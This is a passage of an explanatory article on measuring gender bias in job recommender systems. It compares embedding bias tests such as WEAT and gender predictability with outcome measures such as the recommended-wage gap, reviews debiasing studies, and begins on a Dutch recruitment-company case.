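# Measuring the fairness of job recommenders by the wage gap in their recommendations

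## Job recommenders, text embeddings and the wage gap in recommendations

A job recommender selects or ranks vacancies for a job seeker. Job boards, recruitment companies and public employment services use them because they hold more vacancies than anyone could read. The ranking therefore strongly influences which jobs a person considers. If the jobs shown to women pay less than those shown to men, a recommender can carry past pay differences into the future. Researchers look for this kind of bias in the numerical representations of text that many recommenders use and in the pay of the jobs shown to users.

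### From résumé to ranked list

Most job recommenders follow the general procedure described in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026). The system computes a matching score for each pair of job seeker and vacancy, sorts the vacancies by score and shows the job seeker the top k, where k is usually small. Systems differ in how they compute the score. Some apply expert-written rules about occupations, skills and places. Others use collaborative filtering, which relies on past behaviour, so a vacancy scores well for a user if people with a similar click history clicked on it. Content-based systems compare the résumé with the vacancy, and large sites such as LinkedIn and Indeed mix several methods. Developers also differ in whether they train their systems to predict clicks, applications or hires.

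A content-based system can compare texts using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers (a vector) that represents a word or text, so that similar texts lie close together. The simplest method gives every word a fixed vector, often of 300 numbers, and averages the vectors of all the words in a document. Newer language models take the surrounding words into account. In *CareerBERT*, Rosenberger, Wolfrum and colleagues (2025) trained such a model on matching pairs, such as a job title and the skills that belong to it. Training moves the vectors of matching texts closer together and those of mismatched texts further apart, which places résumés and jobs in the same vector space.

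A common measure of closeness in that space is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(r, v) = (r · v) / (|r| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a toy space with two numbers per text, a bookkeeper's résumé might be at (3, 1), a vacancy for an accounts clerk at (4, 1) and a vacancy for a care assistant at (1, 3). The résumé's similarity to the accounts job is 13/(√10 × √17), about 0.997, and its similarity to the care job is 6/(√10 × √10), or 0.6, so the accounts job ranks first. *Synapse* (2026) describes a full-size version that places a résumé and about 120,000 LinkedIn postings in one space, retrieves the 25 postings with the highest cosine similarity to the résumé and then re-ranks them on their full text.

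A job seeker's gender can affect the recommendations even though no field in the data records it. Suppose the toy space has a third number, which rises with phrases that are more common in women's résumés. A man and a woman have identical experience as bookkeepers, but his résumé is at (3, 1, 0) and hers is at (3, 1, 2). Two accounts vacancies differ only in their wording, which puts one at (4, 1, 0) and the other at (4, 1, 2). His résumé is closer to the first vacancy, with a similarity of 0.997 against 0.897 for the second. Hers is closer to the second, with a similarity of 0.991 against 0.843 for the first. If employers who use the second wording also tend to pay less, the recommender shows her a lower-paid job.

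### Testing the embedding

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of bias measurement. Embedding tests, which the paper calls intrinsic and others call in-vitro, measure only the representations. The best-known example checks whether male words lie closer than female words to words about careers and science. Outcome tests, or extrinsic tests, measure what an application gives its users. The paper's examples include a speech recogniser that makes more errors with African-American dialects and a hiring classifier that wrongly rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

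A more direct test for résumé embeddings is gender predictability, which is how well a classifier can tell gender from an embedding. Researchers report it as accuracy, the share of correct guesses, or as AUC (area under the curve). AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen woman's résumé a higher score for "female" than a randomly chosen man's. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the classifier orders every such pair correctly. The two measures can differ when one group is larger than the other. In a dataset that is 90 per cent men, a program that always answers "man" has an accuracy of 0.9 but an AUC of 0.5.

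Deleting names and pronouns makes gender harder to predict from text embeddings, but it can still be predicted fairly accurately. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles, split equally between women and men. Accuracy in predicting gender ranged from 0.969 to 0.995 with the original biographies and from 0.745 to 0.802 after explicit gender markers were removed, still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

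Some of what remains may reflect real differences in careers. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) ruled that out by having language models write German résumés from 30 real applicant profiles, each paired with 40 different names, so that qualifications were the same under male and female names. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. Classifiers could still reliably tell résumés written under male names from those written under female names, by small differences in the choice of formally neutral words.

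Gender predictability has two weaknesses as a measure of bias. First, it depends on the classifier, so a low score may only reflect a weak classifier. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021), a method based on word frequencies scored 0.75 on résumés without names, hobbies and the most gendered words, while a larger language model scored 0.82 on the same texts. The second weakness, which matters more here, is that an embedding can contain gender information that doesn't affect the ranking. In the toy space, if every vacancy had a zero in the third position, the woman's extra 2 would shrink all her similarities by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. She would get the same jobs as the man, even though a classifier could identify her gender perfectly.

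### Choosing the outcome

An outcome test has to name an outcome, and the literature offers several. One is statistical parity, which asks for equal rates of a given prediction for both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | man)

Here Ŷ = 1 might mean that the system shows the person a management job. Yao and Huang (2017), in *Beyond Parity*, object that equal rates are appropriate only when preferences are unrelated to gender. Where they are related, forcing the rates to be equal can badly damage the recommendations. Another possible standard is that recommendations should be equally effective for different groups, which Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, reports is the most common idea of fairness towards users. This standard is easy to defend for films or songs, but it does not rule out a pay gap in job recommendations. A system that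 predicted everyone's past behaviour perfectly would be equally accurate for women and men, and would reproduce whatever pay difference that behaviour contained.

Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, made an early case for looking at pay directly. Burke imagines a job site whose operator wants women and men with similar qualifications to get jobs of similar rank and salary. Collaborative filtering can work against this goal even though it ignores demographics and uses only behaviour. If men click more optimistically on high-paying jobs, the system learns to show such jobs to users who behave like those men, without any involvement from employers or use of the gender field. Personalization cannot correct this, because it is working as designed. The operator must therefore, in Burke's words, "identify salary as the key outcome variable" and make the algorithm sensitive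 to how salaries are distributed across the protected groups.

Burke offered the clicking difference as a hypothetical, without data, and recognized that equal pay in the recommendations may mean worse recommendations for people who prefer a somewhat lower-paid job with flexible hours, a shorter commute or better benefits. Much of the later disagreement over how to measure the gap is about how far to allow for these preferences.

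### The raw gap and the conditional gap

The recommended-wage gap is the mean pay of jobs recommended to men minus that of jobs recommended to women. It comes in two versions, for which Bied, Gaillac and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness in job recommendations*, give formal definitions (with the sign reversed, women minus men). The raw gap holds nothing constant:

raw gap = E[pay | man] − E[pay | woman]

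where E stands for the average. The conditional gap compares men and women with the same stated job search and qualifications, written Z:

conditional gap = E[pay | man, Z] − E[pay | woman, Z], averaged over the values of Z

The conditional version needs both men and women at each value of Z. If all the applicants for some kind of work are men, there are no women to compare them with. The raw version doesn't have this requirement, and Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) used it for their headline figure in *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*. By their own account, they were the first to apply debiased embeddings to the wage gap in job recommendation.

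The two can differ widely. In a small example, 100 women and 100 men, all equally qualified, each look for work in one of two fields. The recommender recommends everyone a job in the field they asked for.

| Field | Women | Men | Pay of recommended jobs (euros an hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 22 |
| B | 20 | 80 | 28 |

The women's average is 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 28 = 23.20 euros an hour, and the men's is 0.2 × 22 + 0.8 × 28 = 26.80 euros, so the raw gap is 3.60 euros. The gap within each field is zero, so the conditional gap is also zero. The entire raw gap arises because the share of men searching in field B is 60 percentage points higher than the share of women, and field B pays 6 euros an hour more than field A.

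The raw gap can also be zero when the system treats women and men unequally. If the shares are reversed, so that 80 of the women and 20 of the men look for work in the better-paid field B, and the system shows women jobs that pay 3.60 euros less than the men's in each field, the women's average is 0.2 × 18.40 + 0.8 × 24.40 = 23.20 euros. The men's average is also 23.20 euros, even though every woman sees worse-paid jobs than a man with the same search. The size of the raw gap alone therefore doesn't show whether the system treats women and men equally.

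Which version of the gap to prefer depends on what one thinks Z already reflects. In the first example, the conditional gap treats the choice of field as the job seeker's own, and on that view the recommender has done nothing wrong. Burke's stricter standard compares people with similar qualifications, not similar searches, so it would count the whole 3.60 euros as a gap for the operator to address. The choice of controls matters too. If Z includes the wage a person asks for, and women ask for less because they expect less, the conditional gap treats the effect of those low expectations as a preference. Conditioning on too little, on the other hand, holds the recommender responsible for differences that users want.

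Even a raw gap of zero is a weaker condition than statistical parity, because it requires only equal averages. Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, call this condition "mean demographic parity" and take job recommendation as one of their cases. They measure violations by the variance of the group averages, which for two groups of equal size is the square of half the raw gap, or 1.80² = 3.24 in the first example. They count it as an advantage that groups with equal averages can still differ in other ways, such as schedules or remote work. But the raw gap can also be zero when no woman sees the best-paid jobs, for example if every woman sees a job at 25 euros while half the men see jobs at 22 and half at 28.

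### Random recommendations also close the gap

A more basic defect of both gaps is that they don't measure whether people are recommended the jobs they are looking for. Suppose the recommender ignores the résumés and draws one vacancy at random for each person, from a pool that is half field A and half field B. Everyone's expected pay is 25 euros, whatever their gender and whatever they asked for, so the expected raw and conditional gaps are both zero. A single run with 100 women and 100 men would typically be off by about 40 cents in either direction. Half of the recommendations are in the wrong field, yet on the raw gap alone this system scores better than the one that gave all 200 people what they were looking for.

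Testing embeddings for gender information also doesn't show whether the recommendations are useful. If every résumé had the same vector, gender could not be predicted from it better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). Everyone would also get the same list of jobs regardless of their qualifications, so the wage gap would be zero. Debiasing methods remove less information than this, but they may still remove some of what made the recommendations useful. A test of the wage gap should therefore be paired with a test of relevance.

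The usual measure is recall at k, the share of actual hires whose job was among the system's top k recommendations. Twenty random picks from 10,000 vacancies have an expected recall of 0.2 per cent. The French recommender that Bied and colleagues audited in 2023 reached 35 per cent at k = 20.

Recall at k gives a recommender credit only for the job a person actually got, not for other vacancies that would have suited them just as well. Rampisela notes that incomplete records of this sort make recommenders look less effective than they are. The measure also affects how fairness is judged, because the hires come from the same labour market whose bias is in question. A system that shows women better-paid jobs than women used to get will score lower on recall, even if the women would have been glad to apply.

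A drop in recall after debiasing can thus mean either that the recommendations got worse or that they stopped copying an unfair pattern, and recall alone doesn't show which. Bied and colleagues warn that if job seekers discard the new recommendations as irrelevant, the result is a "deadweight loss", with poorer recommendations and no change in inequality. In their view, finding out which has happened requires showing the recommendations to job seekers.

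## Whether bias tests on embeddings predict bias in applications

Anyone who can download an embedding can test it for bias without users, vacancies or salaries, whereas an outcome test requires a working application and records of what it gives people. This convenience helped make embeddings the most common subject of early research on bias in language technology. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which a third of the papers were about bias in word embeddings. Work on debiasing embeddings assumes that a fairer embedding leads to fairer applications, but Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had confirmed this.

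### The Word Embedding Association Test

The most widely used embedding test is the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017 in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair concepts. People pair flowers with pleasant words faster than they pair insects with pleasant words, and psychologists treat the difference in speed as a sign of an association. WEAT uses the cosine similarity between word embeddings instead of speed.

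The tester chooses four lists of words. Two lists of equal length, X and Y, hold the target words, for example male-dominated occupations (programmer, engineer, scientist) and female-dominated ones (nurse, teacher, librarian). The lists A and B hold the attribute words, such as male words (man, male) and female words (woman, female). The association of a target word w is its average similarity to the male words minus its average similarity to the female words:

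s(w, A, B) = mean over a in A of cos(w, a) − mean over b in B of cos(w, b)

The test statistic is the sum of these associations over X minus their sum over Y:

s(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

Researchers usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between the average associations of the two lists divided by the standard deviation over all the target words:

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together

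Suppose "engineer" and "manager" have associations of 0.10 and 0.06, while "nurse" and "librarian" have associations of −0.08 and −0.04. The test statistic is the difference between the two sums, 0.16 − (−0.12) = 0.28. The averages are 0.08 and −0.06 and the standard deviation is about 0.073, so d is 0.14/0.073, or about 1.9. The largest possible d is 2, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in an early draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*. To check whether chance could explain the result, the tester regroups the target words into two equal lists in every possible way and counts how often the statistic is larger. There are six groupings with two words in each list and 12,870 with eight.

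Caliskan and colleagues applied the test to GloVe, a set of word vectors trained on about 840 billion words of web text. Male names were closer to career words and female names to family words, with an effect size of 1.81. Compared with female terms, male terms were closer to mathematics than to the arts (1.06) and closer to science than to the arts (1.24). They also found a correlation of 0.90 between the gender association of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States in 2015. A high score can therefore reflect the labour market accurately, but a job recommender might still carry existing differences forward.

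The effect size is a poor measure of the absolute size of a difference. If every association in the small example were ten times smaller, the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and d would still be about 1.9, even though "nurse" and "engineer" would barely differ in their similarity to "man" and "woman". The score also depends heavily on which words the tester picks.

### Gendered clusters after debiasing

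Early debiasing methods defined bias more simply, as how far a word's vector w lies along a gender direction, w · (he − she). The gender direction is the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she". In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed "hard debiasing", which sets this quantity to zero for every word, such as "nurse", that is not gendered by definition. Words such as "mother" and "brother" keep their gender. In 2018 Zhao and colleagues proposed training a new embedding, GN-GloVe, that concentrates gender information in the last number of each vector, so that users can remove the information by dropping that number.

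In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed that both debiasing methods leave most of the gender information in place. They took the 500 most male and 500 most female words by the original definition, excluding words like "mother", and clustered their vectors into two groups without using gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the gender of another 4,000. Finally, they counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours were male-biased words and correlated that count with the profession's original bias.

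| | Before hard debiasing | After hard debiasing | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words clustered by gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Words classified correctly | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Correlation between a profession's original bias and its male neighbours | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

Debiasing shifts words along one direction and leaves most of the distances between them nearly unchanged. Afterward, "nurse" is no longer closer to explicitly female words than to male ones, but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

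Gonen and Goldberg also ran three of the WEAT gender tests on the debiased embeddings. They used first names as the male and female words in every test, because both debiasing methods worked well on words such as "girl" and "her". All three associations remained statistically significant in both embeddings. So an embedding can do well on WEAT with one list of female words and badly with another.

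They think discrimination is more likely to come from links between implicitly gendered words than from links to "he" and "she". Their example is a résumé classifier that favours men because it has learned from stereotypical cues in past decisions. They did not build such a classifier, however, so their results show that gender information survives in the embedding but not how much it affects an application.

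### Debiased and "overbiased" embeddings

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues directly tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in applications. They trained an embedding, calculated its WEAT score, built an application on it and measured how much worse the application worked for one group than for another. Then they changed the amount of bias in the embedding and repeated the measurements. Only reducing the bias would have given a narrow range of scores, so they also ran the debiasing algorithms in reverse to produce "overbiased" embeddings. If WEAT scores were predictive, they would rise and fall with the gap in the application's performance.

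They altered the embeddings in two ways. Dataset balancing changes the text before training. To debias, it removes some of the sentences that match a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", and to overbias, it removes sentences that contradict one, such as "She was a talented analyst". They never removed more than 5 per cent of the data. The Attract-Repel algorithm changes the vectors after training. To debias, it moves "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", and to overbias, it does the opposite. They chose these methods partly because Gonen and Goldberg's results led them to expect that removing a gender direction would change the WEAT score without changing the application, whereas their own methods do break up the gendered clusters.

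The applications were coreference resolution (working out which noun a pronoun refers to) in English and hate-speech detection in English and Spanish. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", "she" is the farmer, and a biased system is more likely to get this wrong than if the pronoun were "he". For hate speech, the researchers compared how well the system detected abuse of women and of men, or of migrants and of other people. They measured gaps in precision (the share of the system's detections that are right) and in recall (here, the share of true cases that it finds). Each experiment used either word2vec or fastText, two common kinds of word embedding. FastText builds a word's vector partly from fragments of its spelling.

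Testing Spanish embeddings required new word lists. In the existing translation of WEAT, nearly all the nouns for science and for art were grammatically feminine, including *ciencia* and *escultura*, and words of the same grammatical gender have more similar embeddings whatever they mean. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues replaced many of these nouns with words that have both a masculine and a feminine form. They also wrote a new test for bias against migrants, which compares typical first names of migrants and non-migrants with pleasant and unpleasant words.

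Across hundreds of trained models they found no relation that held in all conditions. They describe the correlations in words and scatterplots:

| Application | Relation between the WEAT score and the gap in the application |
|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation with word2vec, for both precision and recall; none with fastText |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall; for recall, positive after Attract-Repel and negative after dataset balancing |
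| Spanish hate speech, gender | No positive correlation in any condition; moderate negative correlation for precision with fastText |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | No overall trend; positive for recall with fastText after dataset balancing, negative for precision with word2vec |

The English hate-speech result gives particular reason to doubt that WEAT predicts bias in applications. For the same application and measure of unfairness, a lower WEAT score went with a narrower recall gap under one debiasing method and a wider gap under the other. The choice of embedding also changed the direction of the precision gap before any debiasing. Systems built on fastText were 10 percentage points more precise for abuse of men than for abuse of women, while systems built on word2vec were 4 points less precise for abuse of men.

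The Spanish results are weaker evidence, because there were fewer data points and the algorithms did not easily produce an even spread of bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that the one positive correlation for migrants is noise. Their printed WEAT formula uses the highest similarity to any attribute word, whereas Caliskan and colleagues use the average, so the scores may not be strictly comparable with those of other studies. All the applications in the study were classifiers, and none ranked jobs. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise researchers to test applications directly instead of using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

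### Matching the words to the application

The one clear positive result was for coreference with word2vec. Of the applications, coreference had the words that best matched the test, since both involve careers. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (Katô and Miyao, 2024) argued that mismatched words might explain the failures elsewhere. One of the standard WEAT lists measures whether male words are closer to mathematics and female words to the arts. The coreference benchmark, WinoBias, measures whether a system tends to treat doctors as men and secretaries as women. An embedding could easily have one of these biases without the other.

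They repeated the English experiments with 45 embeddings that had different levels of bias, and took the words for WEAT from the data used to test each application. For coreference, these were the stereotypically male and female occupations in WinoBias, together with "he", "him", "she" and "her". With these words, the correlation between WEAT and the gap in coreference performance was between 0.83 and 0.91 for both word2vec and fastText. With the standard word lists, it was between −0.22 and 0.11 and never statistically significant.

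Matching the words helped much less for hate speech. The correlations ranged from −0.14 to 0.33 for the gender gaps, and from −0.23 to 0.24 for the gaps between tweets in white-sounding and African-American-sounding English. Katô and Miyao suggest that coreference resembles WEAT because both depend on which occupation word goes with which pronoun. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole text, not just on whether it contains a hateful word.

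The correlation of 0.9 for coreference depended on which words Katô and Miyao chose. They matched the words to the application in both the debiasing step and the test. For the high correlations, they increased or reduced bias in WinoBias's occupation words and others close to them, and for the low ones they altered words about careers, families, science and the arts. The experiment therefore shows that changing the associations an application relies on changes its behaviour, and that WEAT detects the change if it uses the same words. A developer who doesn't know which associations matter can't choose the words this way. Katô and Miyao warn against replacing the application test with WEAT, because embeddings with a WEAT score of zero still had a gap of about 0.1 in F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall.

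Job recommendation is probably more like hate-speech detection in this respect. A recommender that uses text embeddings compares whole résumés with whole vacancies, so a short list of occupations and pronouns doesn't cover the words that determine the ranking.

### Replies from research on language models

Two later papers report closer links in large language models, although neither tests the geometry of an embedding as WEAT does. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, argued that earlier studies had obscured the link by using different measures for the model and the application, so they used the same measure for both. For each of 40 occupations in WinoBias, they calculated how often a model chose that occupation in sentences with a male pronoun, minus how often it did so in sentences with a female pronoun. If a model chose "nurse" in 30 per cent of the sentences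 with "he" and 80 per cent of those with "she", the score for "nurse" would be −50 percentage points.

They first measured what they call intrinsic bias by calculating these scores from the probabilities the model gave to each occupation as the next words of a text. They then presented the same choice to the model as a multiple-choice question, with and without worked examples in the prompt. In four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families, the correlation between the two sets of scores was at least 0.94. In a separate question-answering task, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

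These correlations measure something different from Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues'. They compare occupations within one model, so a high value means that the model treats the same occupations as male before and after prompting. The size of the bias can still change a great deal. In the largest Llama model, the average bias fell from 22 to 10 percentage points when the researchers asked a direct question, and the correlation would have been 1 if every score had halved. The "intrinsic" measurement is also itself a choice between occupations, so it is much closer to an outcome than a cosine between two words is. Sivakumar and colleagues do not claim that the bias in the model causes the bias after prompting.

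More direct evidence comes from *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026), which debiased three small open language models and then measured whether decisions made with them became fairer. The models were Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma 2 (2 billion). Each training question had a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical answer, for example "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" with the options "women" and "men". Training lowered the probability of the stereotypical answer, raised that of the other answer and penalised any difference between the two probabilities. A further term kept the model close to its original behaviour on neutral text. Without the penalty on the difference, training reversed Gemma's bias, so that it chose the anti-stereotypical answer every time.

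With the penalty, the average gap between the probabilities of the two answers fell from 0.560 to 0.059 in Llama, from 0.614 to 0.092 in Gemma and from 0.418 to 0.029 in Phi. Arzaghi and colleagues then used the models for three standard prediction tasks: whether a person has a job, earns more than $50,000 a year, or is a good credit risk. In one set-up, a simple classifier made the prediction from the language model's embeddings, and in the other, the researchers trained the language model itself to answer.

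They compared women and men on accuracy, statistical parity and equalized odds, which measures the difference in error rates. Three models, three tasks and three measures gave 27 comparisons for each set-up. Debiasing narrowed the gap in 24 of them when the classifier used embeddings and in 23 when the language model answered. The changes in statistical parity and equalized odds were statistically significant overall, while predictive accuracy did not change significantly. Six of the seven exceptions involved credit risk, the smallest dataset, where the Llama model's statistical-parity gap rose from 0.050 to 0.118.

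Debiasing reduced bias much less in the applications than in the models. It removed 85 to 93 per cent of the gap on the stereotype questions, but only 0.3 to 3.2 per cent of the statistical-parity gap for income, the task closest to pay. When Llama answered, for example, the income gap fell from 0.308 to 0.303. One likely reason is that each person's description included their sex, and the income records used for training contained a large difference between men and women. A model without any prior stereotype could learn that difference from the records. The experiment is good evidence that debiasing a model usually moves its decisions in the right direction, but it also shows that a model can score almost perfectly on a bias test while its predictions keep nearly all of the original gap.

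### A geometric example

A numerical example shows how an embedding test and a wage-gap test can disagree in both directions. Suppose an embedding represents each text with three numbers. The first measures how much the text is about accounting. The second is positive for female words and negative for male words. The third measures style and is positive for phrases such as "supported the team" and negative for phrases such as "led the team". A woman and a man have the same experience, but her résumé has more phrases like "supported the team" and his has more like "led the team". Debiasing sets the second number to zero in every text.

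| Text | Before debiasing | After debiasing |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's résumé | (4, 1, 1) | (4, 0, 1) |
| Man's résumé | (4, −1, −1) | (4, 0, −1) |
| Accounts assistant, 22 euros an hour | (3, 1, 1) | (3, 0, 1) |
| Accountant, 28 euros an hour | (3, −1, −1) | (3, 0, −1) |

Let "he" be at (0, −1, 0) and "she" at (0, 1, 0). Hard debiasing leaves both words unchanged. Before debiasing, the accountant job has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "he" and −0.30 with "she", so its association in the WEAT formula is 0.60. The assistant job has an association of −0.60. After debiasing, both associations are zero, so this test no longer detects any bias.

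Debiasing doesn't change the recommendations. The similarity between the woman's résumé and the accountant job rises from 0.711 to 0.844, but the assistant job still ranks first, with a similarity of 0.995 before debiasing and 0.997 after. By symmetry, the man still gets the accountant job, so the recommended-wage gap stays at 6 euros an hour. The style dimension alone is enough to determine which vacancy is nearest, much as "nurse" stays near "receptionist" in Gonen and Goldberg's debiased embeddings.

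Measuring gender predictability would have revealed this problem, because a classifier could still separate the two résumés by style. Removing the style dimension too would close the gap, but it would also give the two vacancies identical vectors, so the recommender could no longer distinguish an assistant's job from an accountant's. If style carries information about seniority, losing it would hurt job seekers of both genders.

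Gender predictability can also raise a false alarm when all the vacancies share the same value in the gendered position, whether that value is zero, as in the earlier toy space, or another number. Suppose the woman and the man write in the same style and their résumés differ only in the second number. Hers is at (4, 2, −1) and his is at (4, −2, −1). The job board edits all its vacancies into one house style, which puts the assistant job at (3, 1, 1) and the accountant job at (3, 1, −1).

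| | Assistant, 22 euros an hour | Accountant, 28 euros an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's similarity | 0.855 | 0.987 |
| Man's similarity | 0.592 | 0.724 |

The AUC is 1, yet both people get the accountant job first and the wage gap is zero. To see why, write g for the résumé's second number and c for the value that all the vacancies share. The product in the numerator of the cosine is then

r · v = (r · v without the second number) + g × c

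For any one job seeker, g × c is the same for every vacancy, so it shifts all the products equally. It cannot change their order as long as the vacancy vectors have equal length, which they do when a system rescales every vector to length 1. Deleting the second number would reduce the accuracy of predicting gender from perfect to chance without changing any recommendation.

The same embedding could still do harm in another application. An employer searching for an accountant would see the woman ranked above the man, with similarities of 0.987 and 0.724, despite their identical experience. A job board that showed only vacancies with a similarity above 0.8 would show her two jobs and him none. No test of the résumé embeddings alone can distinguish these cases, because the résumés are the same in all of them. The outcome also depends on the vacancy embeddings and on how the system uses the similarities.

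### Recruitment embeddings in 2026

Two studies from 2026 examine embeddings for recruitment. In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026), a researcher at the recruitment company Randstad, audited six publicly released or specially trained models of the kind that matches résumés to jobs. The audit used public benchmarks and none of Randstad's data or production models. The main benchmark was Bias in Bios, with 99,000 biographies of people in 28 professions. Yadav calculated the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies within each profession and treated lower similarity as a sign of more gender bias.

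The audit compared two ways of adapting a general embedding model. One trains it to separate relevant from irrelevant pairs of texts. The other, knowledge distillation, trains it to reproduce a teacher model's output. The average similarity was 0.776 for the unadapted model and 0.764 after training on relevant and irrelevant pairs, a difference that was not statistically significant. Distillation lowered the average to 0.599, and similarity fell in all 28 professions. On StereoSet, a benchmark of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, the two distilled models also placed stereotypical statements about professions slightly closer to their context, by 0.013 and 0.007.

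Yadav concludes that distillation increases bias, but the evidence from the biographies is fragile. The measure uses only pairs made up of one man's biography and one woman's. If distillation spread all biographies further apart, including those of the same gender, the score would fall even though gender mattered no more than before. Yadav tested whether the result depended on the overall shape of the space by re-centring the vectors and removing their main directions of variation. The difference between the distilled and unadapted models varied with these changes and sometimes reversed. The remaining evidence is the StereoSet result, which is small and comes from 24 comparisons without a correction for multiple testing.

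An earlier version of the audit's analysis treated every pair of biographies as an independent observation, up to 290 million pairs in the largest profession. It gave a p-value of practically zero for a difference in similarity of 0.0046. But each biography appears in thousands of pairs, so there were far fewer independent observations, and Yadav switched to comparing models profession by profession. The audit did not include rankings or pay, and Yadav lists a test of actual rankings as future work.

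Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys went further and measured an outcome, though on the employer's side. After finding that gender remains predictable when explicit markers are removed, they trained models to score the suitability of the synthetic applicants. The dataset gives each applicant several scores, including a fair one and one biased by gender. They trained on the gender-biased scores, because real employers rarely have anything else, and used the fair ones to check the results. They counted, separately for women and men, how many of the top 100 applicants by fair score also appeared in the model's top 100.

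They compared removing gender markers with adversarial debiasing, which trains a representation to serve its task while a second network fails to predict gender from it. The training objective adds the errors of the two networks:

L = L_score + λ × L_gender

The gender network learns to reduce its own error. Before its training signal reaches the shared part of the model, a "gradient reversal" step flips the sign, so the shared part learns to make gender harder to predict. The weight λ sets how strongly it does so. For RoBERTa, one of the nine embedding models, the results were as follows:

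| | Deserving men in the top 100 | Deserving women in the top 100 | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 89.8% | 35.3% | 54.5 |
| Original text, adversarial debiasing | 89.8% | 68.6% | 21.2 |
| Gender markers removed | 79.6% | 66.7% | 12.9 |
| Markers removed, adversarial debiasing | 87.8% | 62.7% | 25.0 |

On the original biographies, adversarial debiasing narrowed the gap for all nine models, but removing the markers usually worked better. With the markers removed, adding adversarial debiasing narrowed the gap for five models and widened it for four, including RoBERTa. Small differences between models mean little, because the fair top 100 contains about 50 women and 50 men, so one applicant changes a group's figure by about 2 percentage points.

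Their figures also allow a rough check on whether gender predictability predicts the gap. Removing the markers lowered both in every model. Once the markers were removed, however, the models from which gender was more predictable did not have larger gaps. Gender was most predictable from OpenAI's larger embedding model, with an accuracy of 0.802 and a gap of 15 points. MiniLM had an accuracy of 0.749 and a gap of 21 points. Across all nine models the correlation is about −0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys also tuned each model separately for accuracy and fairness, which may have hidden a weak relation.

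Neither study measured the pay of the jobs that people would see. Two other studies measured both how predictable gender was after debiasing and the pay of the jobs then recommended. Rus and colleagues used data from a Dutch recruitment company, and Bied and colleagues used data from the French public employment service.

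## A Dutch recruitment company: wage gaps before and after debiasing

Rus and colleagues ran their tests on data from DPG Recruitment, first with ordinary embeddings and then after applying each of two debiasing methods. Two of the four authors worked for the DPG group and the other two for Radboud University in Nijmegen. DutchNews.nl reported in *Algorithms discriminate because people do, jobs agency finds* (2022) that the job site Nationale Vacaturebank had commissioned the research.

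Co-author Gido Schoenmacker described how wording could produce a wage gap. Phrases such as "success oriented" and "winners mentality" are more common in men's résumés and in descriptions of better-paid jobs.

### The résumés and vacancies

The company had the texts, salary ranges and working hours of 12 million vacancies. Job seekers had supplied résumés and chosen at least one industry that interested them from a list of 21. The anonymised texts contained no names of people or companies, no dates and no contact details.

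Rus and colleagues inferred each job seeker's gender from the first name. They excluded the 65 per cent of résumés with missing data and the 3 per cent with ambiguous names, which left 904,576 résumés, 437,403 from women and 467,173 from men. Inferring gender from names puts some people in the wrong group, which would tend to make the measured wage gap smaller than the true one. It also leaves out non-binary people, which the paper lists among its limitations.

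To turn the texts into embeddings, the researchers trained word2vec on the vacancies and averaged the 300-number word vectors in each text. Averaging ignores word order, and a résumé that mentions reporting to a manager shares many words with one that mentions working as a manager, so their embeddings may hardly show the difference in seniority.

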